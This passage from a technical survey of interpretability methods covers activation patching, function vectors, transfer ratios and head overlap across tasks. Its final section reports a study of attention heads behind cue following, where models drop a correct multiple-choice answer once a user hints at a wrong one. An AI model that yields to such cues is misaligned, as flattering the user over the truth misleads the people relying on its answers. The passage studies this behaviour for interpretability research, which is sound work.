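"Same computation" is similarly ambiguous, because a replacement donor can share the computation of either the original donor or the recipient. If it shares the original donor's, the patch should transfer that computation and the effect should remain. If it shares the recipient's, the effect should largely disappear, because the recipient is already performing that computation.

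"Shuffled" can also describe the recipient. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) took donor activations from intact prompts and patched them into "shuffled-label" prompts, whose worked examples pair each input with a random output. A study should therefore state what it shuffled, what it kept and which result it expected.

### Separating a rule from an answer

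*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts that separate a rule from its answer. The task has two rules for groups of three tokens. Under ABA the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second.

Suppose the recipient prompt is "sun map sun, cat dog", which follows ABA, and the donor prompt is "map sun sun, dog cat", which follows ABB. The next token is "cat" in both, so patching a head that carries the answer changes nothing. Patching a head that carries the rule should make the recipient follow ABB and answer "dog".

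The second pair reverses the test with the donor "sun map sun, dog cat", which follows the same rule as the recipient but has "dog" as its answer. Patching a head pushes the recipient towards "dog" if the head carries the answer and changes nothing if it carries the rule.

In Llama-3-70B, the first pair revealed heads in the middle layers, which Yang and colleagues call symbolic induction heads. It also revealed earlier heads that, at the last token of each example, represent a token by its role in the pattern. The second pair revealed retrieval heads in later layers, which fetch the token the rule requires.

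A single pair can sometimes test both explanations. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) studies small language models whose modules exchange messages through a shared workspace. In the recipient's story, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor's story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen instead. The model is asked where the football is, and the patch replaces the message from the module that tracks who holds each object.

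If the receiving module does not use the new message, the model answers "room". If the message contains the donor's finished answer, the model answers "kitchen". If it contains only Bill's name, the receiver retrieves Bill's location from its own memory and the model answers "hospital". In most patching experiments the last two answers are the same word, so a successful patch does not show whether the message carried the answer or only the name.

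He and Wu first checked the test on networks they had built either to pass on an answer or to combine a name with stored facts. The test identified the right mechanism in all 4,096 cases. In their four main models, the patch produced the combined answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. These models are not ordinary transformers, but a researcher can choose donors for attention heads in the same way.

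### Rule transfer between prompts with different tokens

Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested whether the ABA and ABB heads can supply a rule to a prompt that lacks one. The donor prompt contained ten examples of a rule. The recipient prompt contained only the first two tokens of a group, so it did not determine the answer. Of the 208 heads in Gemma 2-2B, Wessel patched 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads at the last token. The table gives accuracy on 200 prompts per rule.

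| Heads patched in Gemma 2-2B | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| 7 induction heads | 31.0% | 41.5% |
| 9 retrieval heads | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| All 16 | 56.0% | 72.5% |
| 16 random heads from outside the circuit | 0.5% | 8.5% |

The same two-token prompt tends to produce the first token after a patch from an ABA donor and the second after a patch from an ABB donor. The difference must come from the donor, so erasure can't explain this result.

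However, the 56% does not measure the effect of the rule alone. The donor ended with the same two tokens as the recipient, so both had the same right answer, and Wessel had selected the retrieval heads because they carry answers. Wessel argues that this is not simple answer copying, since the retrieval heads alone reach only 17.5%. But they might still carry part of the answer, which the induction heads' signal then reinforces.

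Donors with the same rule but entirely different tokens give clearer evidence. Wessel patched only the induction heads in this test. The last column shows the ABA gain from these donors as a share of the gain from matched donors.

| Model and examples in the recipient | Unpatched | Matched tokens | Different tokens | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, one | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
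| Gemma 2-2B, one | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 69% |
| Qwen 3-4B, one | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, none | 2.5% | 35.5% | 38.5% | 109% |
| Gemma 2-2B, none | 1.0% | 31.0% | 23.0% | 73% |
| Qwen 3-4B, none | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 15% |

In Llama, the induction heads appear to carry a rule that doesn't depend on the tokens. The two 83% figures are weaker evidence for this than the zero-example result, because the model already scored 59.5% unpatched and 66.5% when Wessel patched random heads. On the zero-example prompts, accuracy rose from 2.5% to 38.5%.

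In Gemma and Qwen, the transfer is only partial. Wessel considers the zero-example ABA ratio for Qwen uninformative because the matched effect is so small, and reports the result for the ABB rule instead, where different-token donors retained 49% of the gain. The ABA ratio is imprecise, but the difference between 13 correct answers out of 200 with matched tokens and 2 with different tokens is unlikely to be due to chance, so the ABA effect, though weak, failed to transfer.

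Wessel attributes the missing part to token-specific content in the heads. This content could be useful information that the new donor lacks, or a donor token that competes with the right answer. Counting how often the patched model produces the donor's own answer, as in He and Wu's test, would help distinguish the two.

### Function vectors

A function vector averages away most of the content that varies between donors. Todd and colleagues constructed one for each task as follows:

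1. Give the model many prompts with correct worked examples of the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Patch each average separately into prompts with shuffled labels, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Average these effects over many tasks, and select the heads with the largest effects.
4. For one task, add up the average outputs of the selected heads.

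In symbols, for a task $t$ and a set of selected heads $\mathcal{A}$, the vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

where $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on prompts for that task. The researchers then add $v_t$ to the residual stream at one layer of a new prompt. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used 10 of the 448 heads. Across six tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, the vectors raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples, and from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled labels. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten good examples.

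The effect also held when the prompt was worded differently. GPT-J gave an antonym in 55% of completions of "The word 'x', means" with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it. Across 20 other templates without examples, average accuracy on the six tasks rose from 6% to 40%.

Larger changes of format show that function vectors are not purely abstract. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that open-ended and multiple-choice prompts produced nearly orthogonal vectors for the same concept. They then added antonym vectors to Llama-3.1-70B as it completed an open-ended prompt ending in "salty". The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the vector from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53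 points.

Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept in every format. Vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format they came from. Yet in all four models, none of the top five heads selected this way were among the five with the largest causal effects. A donor with different tokens but the same layout would not have revealed this dependence on format, so testing a claim about an abstract rule requires donors that change both the tokens and the layout.

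Wessel built function vectors from 29 heads in Gemma 2-2B and added them to ABA prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of equal size gave 0%. When Wessel ablated the retrieval heads, accuracy with the function vectors fell to 13%, so the vectors supply a rule that later heads must still apply.

Accuracy reached 86% only with the vector multiplied by 25. It was 2% at the vector's original size and 21.5% at 100 times that size. The experiment shows that the vector's direction can trigger the rule, but not that the heads' usual output is strong enough to do so from a single layer.

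### Heads that repair a prompt but do not transfer a computation

Quirke reached a largely negative result in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, which covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. Quirke used zero ablation to select heads whose removal hurt performance on one kind of question more than on the others.

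Time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a promising case. Ablating five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the original output of the top head, 0.0, at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. The head therefore seemed to help the model process the question.

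Quirke then copied the head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. The log probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, but a control donor that required the same computation as the recipient raised it by 1.338. Impossible answers and format distractors also became more probable. The patch had moved general context from the donor's prompt. Without the same-computation control, the first result would have suggested that the head had carried addition into the new prompt.

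The head's position probably explains this. Head 0.0 is in the first layer, so it reads the token encodings before any other layer has processed them. Patching it throughout the prompt is therefore partly equivalent to changing the prompt's words. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* warns similarly about early patches at the tokens that distinguish two prompts.

Other heads failed differently. Of eight representative heads and head sets that acted mainly on the prompt, three transferred broad context and five had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way. In Llama-3-8B, for example, Quirke copied head 8.11's activation between prompts that asked for opposite comparisons of the same numbers. This lowered the log probability of the donor's answer by 0.21, even though restoring the head within its own prompt had repaired most of the damage.

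### Limits of the negative result

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke tested it on signals that should transfer. A function vector in Qwen raised success on comparison questions from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task. When the prompt specified the opposite task, the same vector left success at 0%.

Quirke also trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact internal signal for which operation to perform. When the prompt specified one operation, adding the signal for the other raised the share of answers that followed the added signal from 4% to 94%. The strongest random vector of equal size raised it to 33%, so a weak intervention could have looked successful without this control. The other two runs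 formed no strong signal and were inconclusive.

Neither test shows that patching an attention head in a large model can override an explicit instruction, so the method may be partly responsible for the failures. The full set of controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. Each question type has only 25 questions, written from fixed templates, and the head-transfer results have no confidence intervals. Quirke therefore concludes that the four properties are separate, but does not conclude that transferable heads are absent.

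### Why the two studies differ

The studies tested different kinds of recipient prompt. Wessel's zero-example prompts did not specify the rule, and the one-example prompts already followed the donor's rule. Quirke's prompts required a conflicting computation, which the patch had to override. Quirke's own function vector failed under those conditions, which suggests that this difference matters.

It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wessel's method for selecting heads also involved a conflict. Following Yang and colleagues, Wessel patched heads between prompts with opposite rules and the same answer. With ten examples in each prompt, patching head 14.0 of Gemma 2-2B shifted the logit difference towards the donor's rule by 9.0 on average. So patching a single head can shift the output strongly against a rule that the prompt demonstrates, although an explicit instruction may be harder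 to override.

How the heads were selected may matter more. Wessel's heads had already passed a test of rule transfer, whereas Quirke's had only caused damage when removed. Ablation also finds heads that preserve the wording of a prompt or support the final answer, and there is no reason to expect these heads to carry a computation to another prompt.

The tasks also differ, because following ABA or ABB only requires copying one of two tokens from the prompt, while adding two times requires producing a new answer. Much of that addition may take place in MLPs, which Quirke did not patch. Wessel also patched up to 16 heads together at the last token, while Quirke patched one to five heads, often across the whole prompt.

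Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first would select heads for Quirke's tasks by patching between opposite computations that give the same answer, then repeat the transfer test on new prompts. If the heads then transferred, the selection method would be the likely cause of the disagreement. The second would patch Wessel's induction heads into prompts that state the opposite rule in words, using donors with different tokens. If this failed, the explicit instruction would be a better explanation.

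## Testing the same heads on held-out tasks

In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, copying activations between different kinds of question mostly failed. The same heads could still matter for both kinds while carrying different content for each. To test this, a researcher reuses only the list of heads from the original task and patches those heads on a new task, using donors from the new task's own prompts.

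### Degrees of holding out

Held-out data can differ from the discovery data in only a few names or in almost every respect. The table lists five degrees of difference for heads found on IOI.

| What is new | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Other names and objects in the same sentence | The ranking did not depend on particular prompts |
| Wording | A passive sentence, such as "John was given the bag by" | The heads do not depend on one sentence structure |
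| Variant of the task | Three names instead of two | The heads still matter when the task is harder |
| Task | Naming the colour of an object mentioned earlier | Two tasks rely on the same heads |
| Model | IOI in another model | The same kinds of head develop elsewhere |

Success on prompts similar to the discovery prompts is weak evidence that the same heads matter on less similar ones. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task, in which the model sees four common words and then the first three again. The rankings on 100 discovery prompts and 100 held-out prompts had a correlation of 0.974. Both sets came from the same generator, so the result does not show that these heads do the copying in ordinary sentences.

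A list of heads cannot be carried over to another model. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small has no counterpart in Llama, so the researcher keeps the search procedure the same and compares the kinds of head it finds. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found all the main types of IOI head again in GPT-2 Medium, though some behave differently. GPT-2 Medium's one active negative mover attends only to the repeated name, whereas those in GPT-2 small attend to all the names. Xu found larger differences between models, even in the type of attention pattern that matters for IOI.

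### The protocol and the transfer ratio

For a new task in the same model, the procedure is:

1. Rank the heads and choose $k$ on the original tasks, then freeze the list.
2. Write clean and corrupted prompts for the new task, and check that the model can do it.
3. Patch the frozen heads with donors from the new task's clean prompts, and measure recovery on test prompts.
4. Repeat the whole search on separate discovery prompts from the new task, keep the top $k$ heads, and measure their recovery on the same test prompts.
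5. Repeat step 3 with random and layer-matched heads, and then on unrelated tasks.

The check in step 2 matters because a model that cannot do the task has no behaviour to recover. A researcher who patched a particular token position on IOI, such as the second mention of a name, also has to decide in advance which token in the new task corresponds to it.

Step 4 provides a reference point. If the frozen heads recover only half of the gap, they may be the wrong heads, or it may be that no set of that size does much better. The transfer ratio separates these cases. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the top $k$ heads found on tasks A and B, and $R_B$ is recovery on the test prompts of task B, the ratio is

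$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{R_B(S_A)}{R_B(S_B)}$$

Suppose eight heads found on IOI recover 78% of the gap on IOI and 52% on a task about coloured objects. Suppose also that eight heads found on the coloured-objects task recover 80% of the gap on that task. The transfer ratio is then 52/80, or 0.65. If the recoveries have independent errors, each with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.56 to 0.74.

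Seth and colleagues define the ratio differently in their toolkit, dividing faithfulness on the new task by faithfulness on the original one. Applied to recovery, this would give 52/78, or 0.67, almost the same as the transfer ratio here. The two ratios would differ more if the eight heads found on coloured objects had recovered only 55%. The IOI heads would then be nearly as good as the task's own heads, with a transfer ratio of 0.95, but the other ratio would still be 0.67. Dividing by the original task's score doesn't separate whether the heads transfer from whether a small set of heads can do much on the new task.

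Both ratios become meaningless when the denominator is small. If the task's own heads recover 5% and the frozen heads recover 4%, the ratio is 0.8, but neither set recovers much. A study should therefore report the two recoveries as well as the ratio.

### Transfer between variants of one task

The largest test of this kind found that transfer often fails even within a single task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks:

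- IOI, with 7 variants.
- Entity binding, with 17 variants. The prompt lists objects and their boxes, then asks about one of them, as in "The pen is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the".
- Addition, with 5 variants.
- Completing a repeated sequence, with 3 variants.

The variants changed the difficulty, the syntax or the vocabulary. Rai and colleagues compared only variants that differed in one of these respects, and used only tasks the model could do reasonably well. This left 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

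For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the model's edges as its circuit. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 200 test prompts from the other variant in the pair and compared it with the faithfulness of that variant's own circuit. This is the transfer ratio's comparison expressed as a difference.

Rai and colleagues estimated a noise floor for each variant to decide whether a difference in scores was large enough to count. They drew two bootstrap samples from the variant's test prompts, scored its own circuit on both, and recorded the gap between the scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the gaps as the floor. A circuit failed to transfer to another variant if it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the pair's two floors. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a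 median of 5.6. They excluded one further pair because its floor was about 122 points. The full model and the fully ablated model scored nearly the same on one of that pair's variants, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
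| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 pairs give 272 tests, one in each direction, and 100 failed. Random variation in the test prompts would explain at most about 7 failures, given how Rai and colleagues defined the floor. The overall proportions mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. Sequence completion transferred every time, so changing the prompt does not always matter.

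One of the largest failures came from changing the position of the object asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight objects in eight boxes, the circuit found on questions about the eighth object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions. The circuit found on questions about the first object scored only 0.27 on them, a transfer ratio of 0.29. Rai and colleagues describe this as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but in their full results the first-object circuit scored 0.80 on its own questions. There was no loss in the other direction, as the eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first object, compared with 0.80 for the first-object circuit.

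One-way transfer like this is hard to interpret because one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may be different mechanisms that partly overlap. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of these pairs come from replacing names in IOI with labels such as "Person X", which broke transfer in both directions in all three models. Some of the seven failed only narrowly. In one direction of one pair, the shortfall was 5.9 points and the floor was 5.3.

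The floor covers noise from the choice of test prompts but not from the choice of discovery prompts, and Rai and colleagues compared one circuit per variant. A second search on the same variant might have found a circuit that was several points better or worse, so variation between searches may explain some of the smaller shortfalls, but it is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 66 points.

These counts are for edge circuits, so they don't show how often head sets transfer. If two variants use the same heads but connect them differently, an edge circuit could fail where the head set would succeed. The circuits are also large, since 5% of the edges is about 1,600 in GPT-2 small and about 50,000 in the larger models. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that heads found with one kind of prompt will work on another.

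The same data show how the choice of ratio can mislead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found on two-object entity-binding prompts scored 0.65 on those prompts and 0.79 on eight-object prompts. The circuit found on eight-object prompts scored 0.92 on them, so the transfer ratio is 0.79/0.92, or 0.86. Dividing 0.79 by the original score of 0.65 instead gives 1.22, which makes the transfer look perfect.

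### Why success on pooled tasks is not transfer

A researcher who wants heads that work on several tasks might pool the prompts, run one search, and check the result on each task. Rai and colleagues show why this proves little. They chose pairs of tasks whose circuits mostly failed on each other, ran EAP-IG on a half-and-half mixture of the prompts, and tested the resulting circuit on each task separately. All circuits had the same number of edges. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

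| Discovery prompts | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, although neither task's own circuit works on the other, because the search combined two largely separate circuits. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither.

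A circuit found on a mixed pool can match a task's own circuit even when that task makes up less than half of the pool. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the pool, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful as the circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful.

The effect appeared in all ten comparisons that used EAP-IG, but in only seven of the nine that used plain edge attribution patching. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding. The effect probably also depends on circuit size, because a large circuit can contain two mechanisms and a set of four heads may be too small to do so.

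The same thing could happen with heads. If a search on IOI and coloured objects returns a set of 16 heads that works on both tasks, eight of them might serve one task and eight the other. Pooling tasks is still a reasonable way to search, as long as the test tasks stay out of the pool. With several related tasks, such as prompts that contain different kinds of biasing cue, the researcher can leave each one out in turn and test on it.

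### Heads that recur across tasks

The best-known evidence that tasks share heads comes from Merullo and colleagues, who compared IOI with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium. In the coloured-objects task, the prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of one of them. The team mapped a circuit for each task separately and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search.

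The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) are in both. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. The circuits share most of the heads that detect a repeated word and the movers that copy the answer. The coloured-objects circuit has three "content gatherer" heads in place of the other circuit's three inhibition heads and negative mover. These content gatherers read the question and steer the movers towards the right colour.

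GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the coloured-object prompts correctly, where guessing among the three colours would give 33%. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked as it does on IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap, because it shows that the heads work together in the same way on a different task.

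The seven heads that differ are important. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Blocking three random heads from the same layers did not change accuracy (49.9%). A frozen set of IOI heads would lack the content gatherers, so it could fail a keep-only test on coloured objects despite the 78% overlap.

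Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, came closer to the full protocol. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, giving ten examples of the task in each prompt. They used a method from Todd and colleagues to score each head by how much it contributes to a function vector on 26 tasks. They then ablated the highest-scoring heads on 19 other tasks. Eleven came from the same collection as the first 26, four were variations on tasks in that collection, and four were new tasks that required linking entities with their attributes.

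In all 12 models, ablating the function-vector heads lowered accuracy on the 19 tasks more than ablating induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it. The difference was larger in bigger models. The two groups are related, because function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of a model's heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test on each group, leaving the strongest heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy little more than ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function-vector heads still lowered it a lot.

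This is good evidence that some heads matter across many in-context tasks, including tasks outside the search. However, the test tasks all have the same format, with ten worked examples and a question, so the heads may be specific to it. Yin and Steinhardt also didn't search for heads on the test tasks, so there is no transfer ratio. Finally, ablation shows only that the heads are necessary.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat a word from earlier in the prompt. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word, although the answer is "Beijing". They wrote prompts for 19 relations in four families, such as part–whole relations and categories. For each relation, they trained a mask to find the 80 heads of Llama-3.1-8B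 whose removal best undid the effect. They then removed the same heads on every other relation and measured what share of the lost preference for the right answer this restored.

Some relations are easier to repair than others, so Zheng and Shi subtracted the average score on each target relation. Heads found on the target relation itself scored 0.512 above the average, heads from the same family 0.069 above it, and heads from a different family 0.054 below it. Heads with a below-average score can still repair much of the behaviour. In a separate comparison, heads found on the target relation scored 1.40 on average, which is more than full repair. If both sets of figures cover the same prompts, heads from the same family scored about 0.96 and heads from other families about 0.84, giving transfer ratios of roughly 0.68 and 0.60.

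Much of the effect therefore transfers, and the similarity of the relations makes only a small difference. The effect depends on which 80 heads are removed, since heads that the searches rarely selected scored only 0.08. Zheng and Shi's set with the best average score, 1.46, came from a search on a mixture of all the relations. That mixture included the test relations, so the score is not evidence of transfer.

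### Overlap of heads and transfer of effect

Merullo and colleagues measured how many heads two tasks have in common, while Zheng and Shi measured how well one task's heads work on another. Two tasks can have many heads in common even if one task's heads work poorly on the other, or few in common even if they work well.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits that differ in structure but not in effect. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to complete A B C. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. In each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and three times on a mixed control. This produced 75 circuits, each a set of edges.

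Word frequency alone changed which edges the search selected. In Pythia-410M, circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.446, compared with 0.430 for circuits from different bands. The gap was statistically significant in all five models but never exceeded 0.032. Most of the disagreement between circuits also appeared when the researchers repeated the search with new words from the same band.

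To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all the conditions and added those found in only one band. They compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the band itself}}$$

The result was between 81% and 97%, so edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuit's performance.

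A test that finds no difference might be too insensitive to detect one, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same analysis detected the difference in both structure and effect.

Some circuits transferred better than others. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the searches on rare words kept more edges. This is a good reason to compare sets of the same size when calculating a transfer ratio.

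Their results also suggest that head sets will tend to transfer more easily than edge circuits. When they kept every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. A test of whole heads normally keeps all these connections, so two head sets can perform equally well partly because of connections that neither search would have selected.

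Zheng and Shi's experiment contains an even clearer case of transfer without overlap. For each family of relations, they removed the pooled search's 80 heads from the ranking and kept the next 80. These sets still scored 0.96 on average, close to full repair. Because so many heads can produce the effect, low overlap between two searches does not show that the tasks use different mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues found the opposite case. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first-object and eighth-object circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.41, about 16 times the value for random circuits of that size. The first-object circuit still scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Across all their pairs, overlap was a poor guide to transfer:

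| Circuits compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Same variant, separate halves of the prompts | 0.58 |
| Variants that transfer both ways (median) | 0.54 |
| Variants that transfer one way (median) | 0.55 |
| Variants that transfer neither way (median) | 0.45 |
| Two random circuits | 0.026 |

Only the task pairs where transfer failed in both directions share noticeably fewer heads, and even they share far more than expected by chance. A study that reports only the number of shared heads has therefore not tested whether the heads found on one task work on another.

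### Unrelated tasks

A head set can transfer well just because the model relies on those heads for every task. Testing related tasks cannot reveal this, so the researcher also needs to test tasks that should not depend on the proposed mechanism.

| Effect on related held-out tasks | Effect on unrelated tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The related tasks share the heads |
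| Large | Large | The heads are general-purpose, or the intervention damages the model |
| Small | Small | The heads are specific to the discovery task |

In Huang's study of copying in GPT-2 small, the selected heads passed all the other tests but failed this one. Ablating one of the five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average on held-out prompts. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads, and none of 1,000 random or layer-matched sets did as well as the selected one. But the same ablations also lowered the log probability of the right answer to addition problems by about 0.27. The difference between the drops on the two tasks was not significantly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a rerun with 500 prompts (p = 0.274).

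Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which may explain why they affect both tasks. However, addition was not an ideal unrelated task, because GPT-2 small got every problem wrong. The ablations therefore changed the probability of answers that the model would not have given anyway. The test should use unrelated tasks that the model can do, preferably several. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the selected heads did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001).

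*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured specificity across six tasks and five models, using circuits of heads and whole MLPs. For each task, it compared the fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit with the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the others. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. The tasks ranged from IOI to addition and school science questions, so there was little reason to expect them to share a mechanism.

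The paper uses this result to question how Merullo and colleagues interpret the 78% overlap, since heads that every task needs would also appear in both circuits. Merullo and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, pointing out that the published circuit for the greater-than task shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so overlap is not inevitable. Their repair of the coloured-objects circuit is also hard to explain if the shared heads are just general-purpose.

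The low specificity may also come more from MLPs than from heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks were MLPs. Of the three shared heads, 4.10 attends mainly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. Sets made up only of heads can be much more specific. For example, when Bair and colleagues removed sets of five heads, this affected performance on school mathematics far more than on general benchmarks.

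Yin and Steinhardt's results give some evidence that heads that transfer widely can still have specific effects. They also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th, an older measure of how well it uses context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this advantage more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. On the 19 in-context tasks, ablating function-vector heads did more damage. The function-vector heads in these models therefore don't simply matter more for everything.

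## A complete study of heads that follow biasing cues

Language models often give up a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In October 2026, *Many Biases, One Circuit* traced this behaviour to small sets of attention heads, using most of the procedure described so far. The main difference is in the first step, where the researchers ranked heads by patching each one directly instead of by attribution score.

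### The cues and the paired prompts

A cue is text that points to one option without giving real evidence for it. The search for heads used four types:

- Suggested answer: the user writes something like "I think the answer is B."
- Prior commitment: the conversation contains a fake earlier answer from the model.
- Distractor fact: the prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.
- Wrong few-shot example: the same question appears earlier with a wrong label.

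The questions come from four public benchmarks. Each question has one prompt without a cue and one with a cue that points to a wrong option. A question counts as a flip if the model answers it correctly without the cue but gives the cued letter with it. Instruction-tuned models flipped on 4% to 98% of the questions they could answer, depending on the model and the cue.

The patch copies a head's output at the last token of the uncued prompt into the last token of the cued prompt. The cue makes one prompt longer, but the model gives its answer after the last token in both, so the other positions don't need to match. Recovery here is the share of flips in which the patch restores the correct letter. If the logit difference is −3 with the cue and +3 without it, a patch that closes 40% of the gap leaves the wrong letter ahead and counts as no recovery.

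This patch is a form of noising if the behaviour under study is cue following, because the cued prompt produces that behaviour. High recovery shows that cue following depends on the patched heads as a group. It leaves open whether their cued outputs would mislead the model on an uncued prompt. The reverse patch would test that, but the study does not report it.

### Ranking the heads and patching them together

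The search had four steps:

1. Choose a band of middle layers in each model and collect flips.
2. Patch every head in the band on its own, and rank the heads by how many discovery flips each one reverses.
3. Patch the top 8 heads together on other flips, then the top 16.
4. Repeat step 3 with random sets of the same size.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the band was layers 10 to 22, which contain 416 of the model's 1,024 heads. The researchers fixed the bands before ranking anything, but they extended the search to later layers in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B after seeing the first results.

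| Model | Top 8 heads | Top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |
| Random sets, average | 2–5% | 3–8% |

In Llama, a fifth of the test flips were also discovery flips used in the ranking. This overlap makes little difference, because even if the patch reversed all of those flips, it must have reversed about 90% of the others to reach 92% overall.

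For a fifth model, Gemma-2-2B, the researchers selected seven heads using only suggested-answer flips. These heads reversed 89% of the flips used to select them and 80% of later ones, so testing on the discovery prompts would have overstated recovery by 9 percentage points.

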